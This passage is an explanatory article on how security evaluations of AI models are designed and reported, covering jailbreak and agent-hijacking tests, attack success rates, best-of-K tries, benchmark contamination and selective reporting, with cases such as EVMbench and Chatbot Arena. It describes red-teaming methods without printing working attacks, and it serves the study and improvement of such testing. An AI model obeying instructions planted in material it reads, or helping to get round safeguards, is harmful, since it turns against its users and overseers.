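# Security evaluations of AI models published without peer review: sample size, conflicts of interest and reporting

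## Who publishes security tests of AI models, and what peer review would add

A security evaluation tests how well an AI model or product resists misuse or attack, or how capable it is of carrying out attacks itself. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, and customers to decide whether to trust one. Most of what the public sees of this work comes from company blogs, developers' own reports, institutes' web pages, and preprint servers, which are online archives of papers that no journal or conference has yet judged. Peer review, in which other specialists read and criticise a study before a journal or conference accepts it, often comes months later, if at all.

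Most published "security" tests of AI models also cover safety, which causes some confusion. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports on a workshop where Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, defined "AI security" as protecting AI systems from the outside world and "AI safety" as protecting the outside world from AI. Tricking a model into explaining a crime is a failure of both, because it attacks the model and endangers other people.

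### The kinds of test

The most common test measures how well a model resists harmful requests. The tester asks the model for things it should refuse, such as help with fraud, and often words the request to get round the model's safeguards (the refusal training, filters and monitors that developers add to stop harmful use). People in the field call a successful attempt a jailbreak.

Hijacking tests concern agents, which are models that use tools to read email, browse the web or run code for a user. The tester plants a hostile instruction in material the agent will read during a legitimate task, then records whether the agent follows it. The user is the victim of a hijacking, not the attacker as in a jailbreak.

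Tests of offensive cyber capability put the model in the attacker's role. It might have to break into a simulated network or complete a "capture the flag" exercise, where the goal is to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. A high score is a warning, but it is less clear how serious a warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says one job of an outside reviewer is to check whether such exercises test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving.

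An audit of a whole product also covers the software around the model. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security incidents at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Stanford workshop that flaws can occur anywhere in an AI system, and that about half of those she had seen would disappear if developers followed ordinary secure-programming practice. A model's good result in a security test is therefore fairly weak evidence that the product built on it is secure.

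### From one request to a percentage

In a hypothetical test, the tester assembles a test set of 100 harmful requests, perhaps by sampling from a larger benchmark (a published collection of tasks with a scoring rule). One request asks for a message that would trick a pensioner into giving away a bank password.

The tester sends the request to the model through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules used to run the model. A judge, who may be a person but is often a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the model's reply counts as a successful attack. Judges count a polished, usable message as a success and a flat refusal as a failure, but they disagree about vague half-attempts.

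Suppose the judge counts 20 successes. The attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the test counts as achieved, is 20%.

If the tester tries every request ten times and counts it as achieved if any try works, the success rate might rise from 20% to 45%. The 20% is a one-attempt rate, and the 45% is a best-of-K rate with K equal to 10. Both are true of the same model, so a headline figure is almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries.

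The 100 requests are used to estimate a wider quantity, such as the share of all criminals' fraud requests that the model would fulfil. Statisticians call this quantity the estimand. A confidence interval expresses part of the uncertainty in the estimate. It is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 20 successes in 100, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of roughly 13% to 29%.

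That range assumes 100 independent requests. If the tester wrote 20 requests and reworded each of them five ways, and the model treats all five rewordings alike, the test provides only as much information as 20 independent requests. Its effective sample size is then 20, and the range widens to about 8% to 42%. No formula can correct for the difference between the requests a tester thought of and the ones criminals would send.

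### Who publishes, and what they disclose

Vendors are companies that sell AI security products or services and also publish tests of models. In a well-known case, Cisco tested the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in early 2025. A vendor's post usually gives a headline attack success rate, the names of the models and an outline of the method, but vendors more often keep the model's replies and the judge's exact rules private. Because alarming results help to sell protection, a vendor also has a conflict of interest, which is a financial or other stake that could influence how it designs, runs or reports a test, whether or not it did.

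Developers have the opposite incentive. They publish their tests mostly in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its capabilities, risks and safeguards. These tests usually cover more than outsiders' tests can, because developers can test versions of the model that outsiders can't access, including ones with the safeguards switched off. System cards usually leave out the test requests, partly to avoid helping attackers. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained at the Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles capability scores, accepts that developers may cherry-pick the results they report. To offset this, it also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether they are good or bad.

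A contracted evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model under an agreement with its developer, and the terms of that agreement shape what it may publish. Some evaluators check the developer's own tests, some apply their own methods, and some provide expertise the developer lacks. The Frontier Model Forum includes replication, the re-running of a test, among these services. But it acknowledges that replication may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including exact prompts and scoring rules, and that these are often hard to get. It also says the field has few qualified organisations and no technical standards, which makes different evaluators' results hard to compare. These admissions deserve some weight because the Forum represents the companies being tested.

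Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, sell nothing and sometimes get access to a model before its release. Their reports generally describe methods and overall results but leave out details that an attacker could use. The institutes have interests too, if only because their governments usually want their domestic AI industry to thrive.

Independent researchers have less money and mostly work with the same access as the public. They are the most likely to share code, prompts and full transcripts, though many do not. They can publish in very few steps. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that his process for flaws in AI models was "write research paper, upload to arXiv", the preprint server that most computer scientists use. He wished AI had settled rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when, as conventional security testing does.

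### What reviewers check

*A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) lists three functions of peer review: verification, gatekeeping and improvement. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sets out what reviewers of AI tests should check in its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026). Reviewers of a new benchmark judge how rigorously its makers designed the tasks and selected the items, and whether another team could re-run it from the paper. Reviewers of a new evaluation method judge whether its statistics are sound. Authors whose main contribution is a reusable tool must supply working code. Other authors may withhold their code if they explain why, and the reviewer then decides whether the paper has enough detail for readers to assess its claims without it.

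If the invented fraud test were peer reviewed, an outside reviewer with no stake in the result could ask where the 100 requests came from, how many times each was tried and who did the judging. The researchers would have to answer before learning whether the conference would accept the paper.

Conferences and journals also commonly ask authors to declare who paid for the work. In *Measuring what Matters*, a study of AI benchmarks published by NeurIPS, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) name Sony, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute among their funders, which readers can consider when judging the study. Company blogs have no editor to require this disclosure.

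NeurIPS does not ask its reviewers to repeat experiments, and they need not read the supplementary material, where details such as full lists of prompts tend to appear. Keita and Homan (2026) argue in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* that reviewers have tight deadlines and no budget for repeating experiments, so they accept the reported numbers without checking them. Keita and Homan are promoting their own verification software, which gives them a reason to overstate the problem, but the figures they cite from a study by Olszewski and colleagues are harder to dismiss. That study examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences over a decade. Only 40% came with code or other materials, and only 44% of the available materials ran successfully, which leaves working code for about 18% of the papers. Some of the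 conferences had set up committees to check such materials, but the committees made no statistically significant difference. Even code that runs may fail to produce the numbers in the paper.

The best measurements of how much peer review improves what a paper discloses come from the life sciences. Carneiro, Queiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing quality of reporting between preprints and peer-reviewed articles*, scored preprints and the later journal versions of the same papers against a checklist of details that a reader would need, such as the statistical test used and any conflict of interest. The journal versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of the items (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.0). *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* compared 78 preprints of clinical trials with their journal versions and found similar improvements.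 For items such as who was blinded to the treatment, between 6% and 8% of the trials added the information in the journal version. The study protocol, the plan that lets a reader check what the researchers set out to measure, was added in 18% of the journal versions and dropped from 6%.

So peer review improved these papers, but only slightly. Most were written for journals from the start, and probably already included much of what reviewers would demand. A vendor's blog post isn't written for reviewers, so review might change it much more, but neither study provides direct evidence of this.

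### The case for publishing without review

The main argument for publishing without peer review is speed. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of model capability. In its 2026 analysis, the leading model changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch counts any rise as a change of lead, including some within the confidence intervals, and notes that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen several stays. NeurIPS opened its 2026 reviews on May 29 and set September 24 for decisions, almost 17 weeks later. A paper testing the leading model when reviews opened could easily be about the third-best model by the time of the decisions. Medical journals were not much quicker during the pandemic. The 78 COVID trials took a median of 94 days to get from preprint to journal.

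Someone who has to choose a model this month cannot wait for peer review, and neither can people already exposed to a flaw. Confidentiality is also an obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum points out that exact replication may be impossible when it would reveal sensitive techniques or trade secrets, and sharing the material with anonymous reviewers raises the same concern.

Urgency is a good reason to publish before peer review but a poor reason to skip review entirely, because researchers can post a preprint and still submit the same paper. Many do, so NeurIPS has to warn its reviewers not to search arXiv to find out who wrote the papers they are reviewing.

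### How much reviewed work gets through with the same faults

Acceptance at a good conference is a noisy signal of a paper's quality. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run by the chairs of NeurIPS in 2021, who sent a random tenth of submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the other. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. This was only moderately better than chance, since random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on about 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other, whereas a rejected paper had only a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. These results are consistent with the conclusion of the chairs who ran a smaller version in 2014, that review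 is better at identifying poor papers than good ones.

Plain errors also get through peer review. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and one journal. It flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flags by hand and confirmed 263 (83%), though this figure calls for some caution because they were checking their own tool. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. It also missed errors, catching 60% of the 90 that the team planted in their own papers.

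Missing information may be harder to catch than wrong information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through a range of AI reviewers. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all details that Litvak had deleted. Seven is a very small number, and human reviewers may do better, but the pattern matters for security tests, whose reports can omit the number of tries or the judge's rules.

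The evidence closest to security testing comes from Bean and colleagues. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, most published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts read the rest and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, the experts answered a questionnaire about what the benchmark claimed to measure, how its makers chose the tasks and how they scored the answers.

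All 445 papers had passed peer review, but only 16.0% (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The rest give readers no help in judging whether a difference between scores of 62% and 58% is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is named for. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give the example of "harmlessness", which is roughly what a test of harmful requests measures.

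The study's percentages depend somewhat on who read the papers. Pairs of experts read 46 of them independently, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 445 benchmarks cover subjects from reasoning to writing code, and only a small share test security. Bean and colleagues also point out that their method leaves out benchmarks that industry labs release without formal review, so their figures cannot show whether unreviewed tests are any worse. The 16% figure does show that readers cannot assume a reviewed paper includes error bars.

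## Deciding what the test should show and choosing the test cases

Error bars only help if readers know what the number estimates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, complain that testers often jump from a vague idea like "safety" to a set of prompts, a judge and a table of attack success rates, without deciding what the rates measure. It is better to begin with the claim the test is meant to support, because different claims need very different test cases.

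### From a result to a claim

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, imagine a team that tries two jailbreaking methods on the same model. The new method succeeds on 65% of the requests and the old one on 40%. If the team says only that the new method did better in this experiment, it is making a descriptive claim, which is true. If it says that the new method would also do better on other requests, it is making an inferential claim, which depends on how well the tested requests represent the others. If it says that the new method is superior, or that the model is unsafe, it is making an evaluative claim, which also depends on whether the success rate measures what people mean by "superior" or "unsafe".

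Drug trials have the same structure. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors can expect the same benefit in other patients only if those in the trial were representative, and they also need to know about side effects and cost before they call the drug better.

A test with flawless statistics can still fail to support the claim based on it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining a harmful response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A tester could measure that precisely and learn nothing about safety. Most jailbreak studies define safety as refusing harmful requests. This definition is more sensible but incomplete, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

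To define the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model with three parts: a rule for what counts as success, a distribution of the goals that attackers have, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the model and how many tries they get. For a single try, the estimand is then

α = Pr[s(L(P), P) = 1], with P drawn from D.

Here P is a harmful request, D is the population of requests, L(P) is the model's response, and s is the true rule for success, which equals 1 when the attack succeeds. The published attack success rate is computed with the test set in place of D and a judge in place of s, and either substitution can introduce an error.

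The choice of D can matter more than anything else. Suppose the invented fraud test had 50 crude requests and 50 elaborate ones, and the model fulfilled 2 of the crude ones and 18 of the elaborate ones. The overall rate is 20%. If nine in ten real fraudsters send crude requests, the true rate is about 7%, and if nine in ten send elaborate ones, it is about 33%. Testing 10,000 requests in the same half-and-half mix would make the 20% estimate very precise but no closer to the true rate.

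### One success, and none

A tester who wants to prove that a weakness exists doesn't need a population. One working scam message from a chatbot proves that the chatbot can produce one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticisms. Hand-picked cases are ideal for it. The tester can be as cunning and unsystematic as they like, provided somebody else can see the response and knows which version of the model gave it.

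A single successful attack does not show how often the attack works. Nor does it show whether a rival model is safer, because the tester may have spent a week on one model and an afternoon on the other. Measuring a success rate requires a defined population of attacks, and ranking models requires using that same population for every model.

A test is harder to interpret when every attack fails. A recent example involves smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In February 2026, OpenAI, the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in these contracts. At launch, the best agents found 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, then tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened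 after the models came out. Each agent had six hours per theft to reproduce a profitable attack in an isolated copy of the blockchain. None of the 110 attempts succeeded.

The null result on the 22 contracts is more informative than most. Real attackers had already taken money from all of them, so success was possible. Four of the five agents had also scored between 32% and 61% on EVMbench's exploit tasks in much the same harness, so the test setup could detect a success. Many published tests lack such a control. For example, if no jailbreak works on a new model, the model may be robust or the jailbreaks may be weak, and the tester can only find out which by running the same attacks on a model known to be vulnerable.

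Even so, the 0% success rate comes from a small sample that Peng and colleagues did not draw at random. The five agents attempted the same 22 thefts, so the attempts are far from independent, and even a random sample of 22 with no successes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. The researchers also tested only models that were available in early March 2026, under one time limit and with no hints. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026) quotes a post by Zhou, who co-founded the blockchain security company BlockSec, that summed up the result as "Exploit success: 0%". The result is decent evidence that those agents could not reliably carry out such thefts by themselves, but weak evidence about whether AI can replace human auditors, whose job is mainly to find flaws. The best agent found 13 of the 20 flaws on which the researchers managed to grade it.

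### Which requests belong in the test

Testers can't draw a random sample of the harmful requests that people will send to a chatbot, because no complete list of them exists. They instead write their own requests or use someone else's benchmark, so the population is limited to requests the writers thought of.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how this can affect a result. Chu and colleagues had earlier written 160 "harmful" requests for a large comparison of jailbreaks, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use taken from the policies of OpenAI, Google, Meta and other providers. Models fulfilled between 31% and 52% of these requests without any jailbreak, and 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content. These rates meant that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the requests were flawed.

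One of the adult content requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions on adult websites work. Few people would call a helpful answer to either a security failure. In the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only 1 of the 10 requests, while 7 were borderline and 2 were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. But a model could have scored 90% without clearly violating the policy by answering only the other nine requests.

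The check reflects one team's judgement, and a stricter reader might count most of the seven borderline requests as violations. That would support part of the original finding, but the 80% figure would still not measure anything well defined. As an easy precaution, evaluators can have two people who did not write the requests mark each one against the written policy before the test starts, then drop or separately report those on which they disagree.

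With ten requests in each category, the overall success rate gives political campaigning the same weight as every other forbidden use, regardless of how common or serious each one is. The tester can report the categories separately, or choose weights and justify them.

Selecting cases by hand led to a different confusion with EVMbench. The 72.2% is the score on the exploit tasks, which contained 24 of the benchmark's 120 flaws in Peng and colleagues' rerun, but Zhou's post described it as the share of "smart contract vulnerabilities" that AI can exploit. Selecting cases for an exploit test is reasonable because each one needs a working practice environment and an automatic check for theft. But the result then applies only to the selected cases, and OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) acknowledges that many widely used contracts get much more scrutiny than those in the benchmark and may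 be harder to exploit.

If no good list of test cases exists, a tester can still draw at random from an imperfect list and name that list. The evidence then supports a modest inference, such as "The model fulfilled 20% of a random sample from this benchmark."

### Which version, and with which settings

The name of a model is usually not enough to identify which version was tested. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 did well on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which the public votes for the better of two responses. The organisers then said that the version on the leaderboard was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). A customer who read the score and downloaded Llama 4 would have got a different version. A security test can mislead customers in the same way if a developer tests a version with extra filters and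 sells access to one without them.

Small version changes can have large effects on scores. In Peng and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro found 16.7% of the EVMbench flaws and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 35.0%. EVMbench had included only the older of the two. When a comparison between companies uses one company's newest model and another's previous model, the difference in scores mostly reflects the models' release dates.

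A model's score also depends on its harness, the agent software it runs in. EVMbench generally ran each model in its own developer's harness, so a reader cannot tell how much of a score is due to the model. Peng and colleagues ran three models in more than one harness, and an open-source harness beat the developer's own in five of six comparisons, by up to 5 percentage points. They ran most configurations only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance. Unexpectedly, they also found that GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher on the exploit tasks at its minimum reasoning setting than at its maximum.

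Testers have to decide whether they are comparing models or products. To compare models, they should use the same harness and settings for all of them. If they are comparing products, they should test each one as its customers get it, including its filters and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Either is reasonable, but the two designs measure different things and can produce different rankings.

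Few published results allow readers to check these choices. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 results from 635 AI benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. The collection covers AI benchmarks in general and depends partly on automatic extraction, so the true figure for security tests could be somewhat different, though it would have to be much lower to indicate good reporting.

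### When the model has seen the answers

A test is contaminated when a model's training data include the test cases or their solutions. The model may then do well from memory but fail on the new cases that the test was supposed to represent. Contamination mostly affects tests of offensive skill, where each task has a right answer, but a developer can also train a model to refuse the exact requests in a well-known jailbreak benchmark.

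Less than two weeks after EVMbench's release, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that the models had probably read some of the audit reports behind the test cases. Most of the cases come from public audit contests held in 2024 and 2025, and the training data of the best models extend to the middle of 2025 (May for Claude Opus 4.6 and August for GPT-5.2, by OpenZeppelin's account). EVMbench's makers had cut off the agents' web access during the test so that the agents could not look up the solutions. They had also added a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the benchmark out of future training data. Neither measure removes what the models have already learned from the reports.

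OpenZeppelin inferred this from dates and did not measure whether any model could recite a report or did better on older cases than on newer ones. Peng and colleagues made the same inference and estimated that about 36 of the 40 code collections in EVMbench predate August 2025.

Their own data allow a rough check of whether memory explains the EVMbench scores, although they don't use the data this way. If memory explained most of the scores, agents should have found a smaller share of the flaws in the 22 recent thefts, which no model could have seen. Seven of the eight configurations tested on the thefts found a larger share. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 47.5% to 65.0%. This is evidence against the idea that the agents were mainly remembering, but it doesn't rule out contamination in EVMbench, because the thefts may have been easier to diagnose, with a single serious flaw in each.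 Exploit scores fell to zero on the thefts, which suggests that memory did matter, but the conditions for exploiting them were also stricter.

OpenZeppelin's researchers also concluded that four flaws that the answer key lists as high severity are not flaws. They argue that in two of the four, the contract's programming language would automatically cancel the supposed attack. They reviewed only the cases from after August 2025, which models were least likely to have memorised.

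All four come from audits of Tempo, a new blockchain for payments. Paradigm's *Introducing EVMbench* mentions that some tasks use unreleased contracts, and the Tempo cases are probably among them. Unpublished material is the best protection against memorisation, but few outsiders have had the chance to find mistakes in it. OpenZeppelin did not review the older cases, so they may be just as bad.

The benchmark's makers have published statements that conflict with this critique, though not in reply to it. OpenAI says its team ensured the flaws in the repair tasks were exploitable, and Paradigm says each task has an answer key that proves it can be solved. Both sides could be right if the four disputed flaws appear only in the detection tasks, which don't require an agent to carry out an attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's announcement gave 117 flaws and a top exploit score of 71.0%, instead of the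 earlier 120 and 72.2%. It does not explain the change or mention OpenZeppelin.

OpenZeppelin competes in this market and ended its critique by promising news of its own AI security work, so its general remarks about the value of human experts probably deserve some skepticism. Its four specific objections need less skepticism, because EVMbench's tasks are public and anyone with the skills can run the disputed attacks.

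### Reporting only the good results

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the tester runs it many times and publishes only the best result. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, all of which would fulfil 20% of harmful requests, and tests each one on a fresh random sample of 100. By chance, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 13%. If the developer publishes only that score, the model will look about a third safer than it is, even though every number in the report is true.

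The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which measures how much people like a model's responses and is not a security test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of the Arena's head-to-head contests and found that developers could test many versions of a model under anonymous labels and then publish the score of only one. It counted 27 versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out.

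*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports submitting the same model to LMArena's leaderboard twice under different labels, to show that luck alone could help a developer. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

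The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate, and estimates the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

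The duplicate experiment allows a rough estimate that relies on neither. Its confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard errors too high, or a little over 20 points, and less with more votes per model. LMArena is therefore probably closer to the true size of the bias. Some of the larger gain in the simulation comes from versions that really are better, and there is nothing wrong with releasing the best version.

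LMArena's strongest argument is that the bias fades because the released model keeps collecting new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the leaderboard's rules as of April 2026, which build on this argument. Developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw unreleased ones, but a model's score is marked as preliminary until it has received enough votes after release. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. These rules are an improvement for a leaderboard that keeps collecting votes. When a company publishes a security report only once, however, no new results come in afterwards to correct scores that were high by luck.

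Leaving out models has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the leaderboard's 243 public models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in contests, while the site officially listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. In a security report, the simplest case would be a vendor that tests twelve models and shows only the five that did worst, which readers can notice only if they know twelve were tested.

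Testers can also mislead by deciding when to stop based on the results so far. Suppose two models are equally safe. A single comparison at the usual 5% significance level will wrongly show a difference 5% of the time. If a tester instead checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the rate rises to about 19%. An honest tester can make the same mistake by running another hundred requests because the result "isn't clear yet".

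*The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. LMArena has an interest in defending its own product. NeurIPS later accepted the paper, and the abstract in the conference listing replaces "Meta" with "one provider".

### Registering the plan in advance

The standard remedy for selective reporting is pre-registration, in which researchers deposit a dated plan with a third party before the test. For a security test, they would specify the claim, the population of requests and how they will sample it, the exact models and settings, the number of tries, the judge's rules, when testing will stop and which results they will publish. Readers can then compare the report with the plan.

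*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the most detailed recent advice, though it covers experiments on people who use AI, not benchmarks. It recommends that an independent party confirm, with a timestamp from before data collection, that the plan was complete. It also warns that pre-registration gives only weak protection if researchers don't disclose their outcomes. For example, a company could register ten plans and publish only the one that turned out well.

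A timestamp on a registered plan is much less convincing for a quick test of a public model than for most drug trials. Nobody can secretly run a three-year trial before registering it, but a tester can send 100 requests to a public chatbot in a few minutes, look at the results and then register a plan to do the same thing. The timestamp is more convincing if the tester doesn't yet have access to the model, or draws the requests only after registering the plan.

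Pre-registration also doesn't suit open-ended attacks, where a skilled tester changes approach after every response. Requiring it could discourage these attacks, which find many of the surprising weaknesses. The tester can explore freely, report any weaknesses found as proof that those weaknesses exist, and register a plan only for the later test that measures a rate.

### Random sampling with a published seed

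A computer draws a "random" sample by starting from a number called the seed and following a fixed procedure. Anyone with the same list of requests, the same program and the same seed will get the same sample. If a tester publishes all three, readers can confirm that nobody swapped out inconvenient requests.

However, a tester can try a thousand seeds and publish the one that gives the most favorable sample. The plan should fix the seed in advance or, better, name a future number that the tester cannot control, such as the result of a particular lottery draw. Using a future number costs nothing and also solves most of the timestamp problem, because the tester cannot know in advance which requests it will select. A tester who has already tried the entire list will still know roughly what results to expect.

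Random sampling does not improve the list it draws from. A random sample of Chu and colleagues' 160 requests would still contain questions about dating apps.

### Keeping the test data secret

Keeping test data secret is the most direct protection against contamination. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a general programme that uses secret test data. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. NIST will name each model and publish its scores with measures of uncertainty.

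The programme started with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so none of them is a security test. A secret test set can be as unrepresentative as a public one, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that results on so few tasks should not be expected to carry over to new ones.

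Test cases are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every test request. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect all the prompts sent to those models. In their experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the benchmark is a fixed set of 500 items scored by an AI judge and does not represent the live leaderboard. The fixed set makes the experiment more relevant to security tests whose items are also fixed.

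The main disadvantage of keeping a test set secret is that outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the supposedly harmful requests that were harmless because Chu and colleagues had published them, and OpenZeppelin could dispute four answers in EVMbench because it was open. Had both test sets been secret, the 80% success rate for political requests and those four answers would probably have gone unchallenged. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators, defined as organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process. Those risks are greater when nobody else runs the same test, and Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection.

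Technical methods may eventually allow rigorous testing when the data, the model or the benchmark cannot be shared. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's AI centre and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, are working on such methods. NIST (2026) expects the research to inform voluntary standards.

In the meantime, a tester can keep the requests secret while the test is in use, let one or two independent experts inspect them under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the whole set when a new one replaces it. Some requests, such as detailed questions about weapons, would be too dangerous to publish even then, so readers would have to rely on the inspectors. Publishing ordinary fraud requests after a delay would do very little harm, since old test sets are of limited use to criminals, and it would considerably help anyone who wants to check whether last year's scores meant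 anything.

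## Running the test and scoring the answers

Two testers can send the same requests to the same model and publish very different success rates. One may try each request once and the other hundreds of times, or their judges may make different mistakes. In tests of agents, the rate also depends on the tools and budget the tester provides and how cheating is scored.

### How many tries each request gets

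Suppose a model has a probability p of fulfilling a particular request each time somebody sends it. The probability that it refuses once is 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the probability that it refuses all K of them is (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392. The same model therefore looks very safe when tested with one attempt and almost defenceless when the test counts any success in 392 attempts.

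Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. Huang and colleagues had generated 392 responses to each request with the new method and sent the most promising one to the judge, but they generated only one response with the older method. Because the new method had so many more tries, the comparison can't show which method is better.

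Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment and calculated both rates. The one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the conditions that were supposed to make the models more vulnerable. The large gains appeared only when they counted the best of many varied responses.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar in Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 jailbreaks, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per request but tried the unaltered requests only once. On one of the safest models in that study, 31% of the unaltered requests succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others less than 60%. The two teams used different judges and settings, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but a jailbreak's success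 rate is weak evidence that it works unless it is clearly higher than the rate from repeating the unaltered request.

The formula for converting a one-attempt rate into a best-of-K rate doesn't work for a whole test set, because p differs between requests. In the invented fraud test, the model fulfilled 20% of the requests in one try and 45% in ten. With the same one-try rate, the ten-try rate could have been anywhere from 20%, if the model always fulfilled a fifth of the requests and never the rest, to 89%, if every request had a 20% chance on each try.

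The choice of K can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model X always fulfils 20 of the 100 requests and never the other 80, while model Y has a 5% chance of fulfilling any request on each try. X looks four times as dangerous as Y with one try per request (20% against 5%), but Y looks twice as dangerous as X with ten (40% against 20%).

The right K depends on the attacker. A fraudster with a simple script can send a request hundreds of times, but someone who hides an instruction in a single email may get only one chance to hijack the agent that reads it. The formula also assumes that nothing changes between tries. In practice, attackers learn from refusals, which raises their chances, and services may suspend an account after the first few harmful requests, which lowers them.

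A tester who logs the result of every try can report the rate for one attempt and for several larger values of K, though ten tries at one request provide less information than ten different requests. Without this log, testers often can't fix a bad comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for this reason, and they found that published studies often don't clearly define "attack success rate".

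### What the judge gets wrong

Even with one try per request, the published rate depends on the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship as

expected rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

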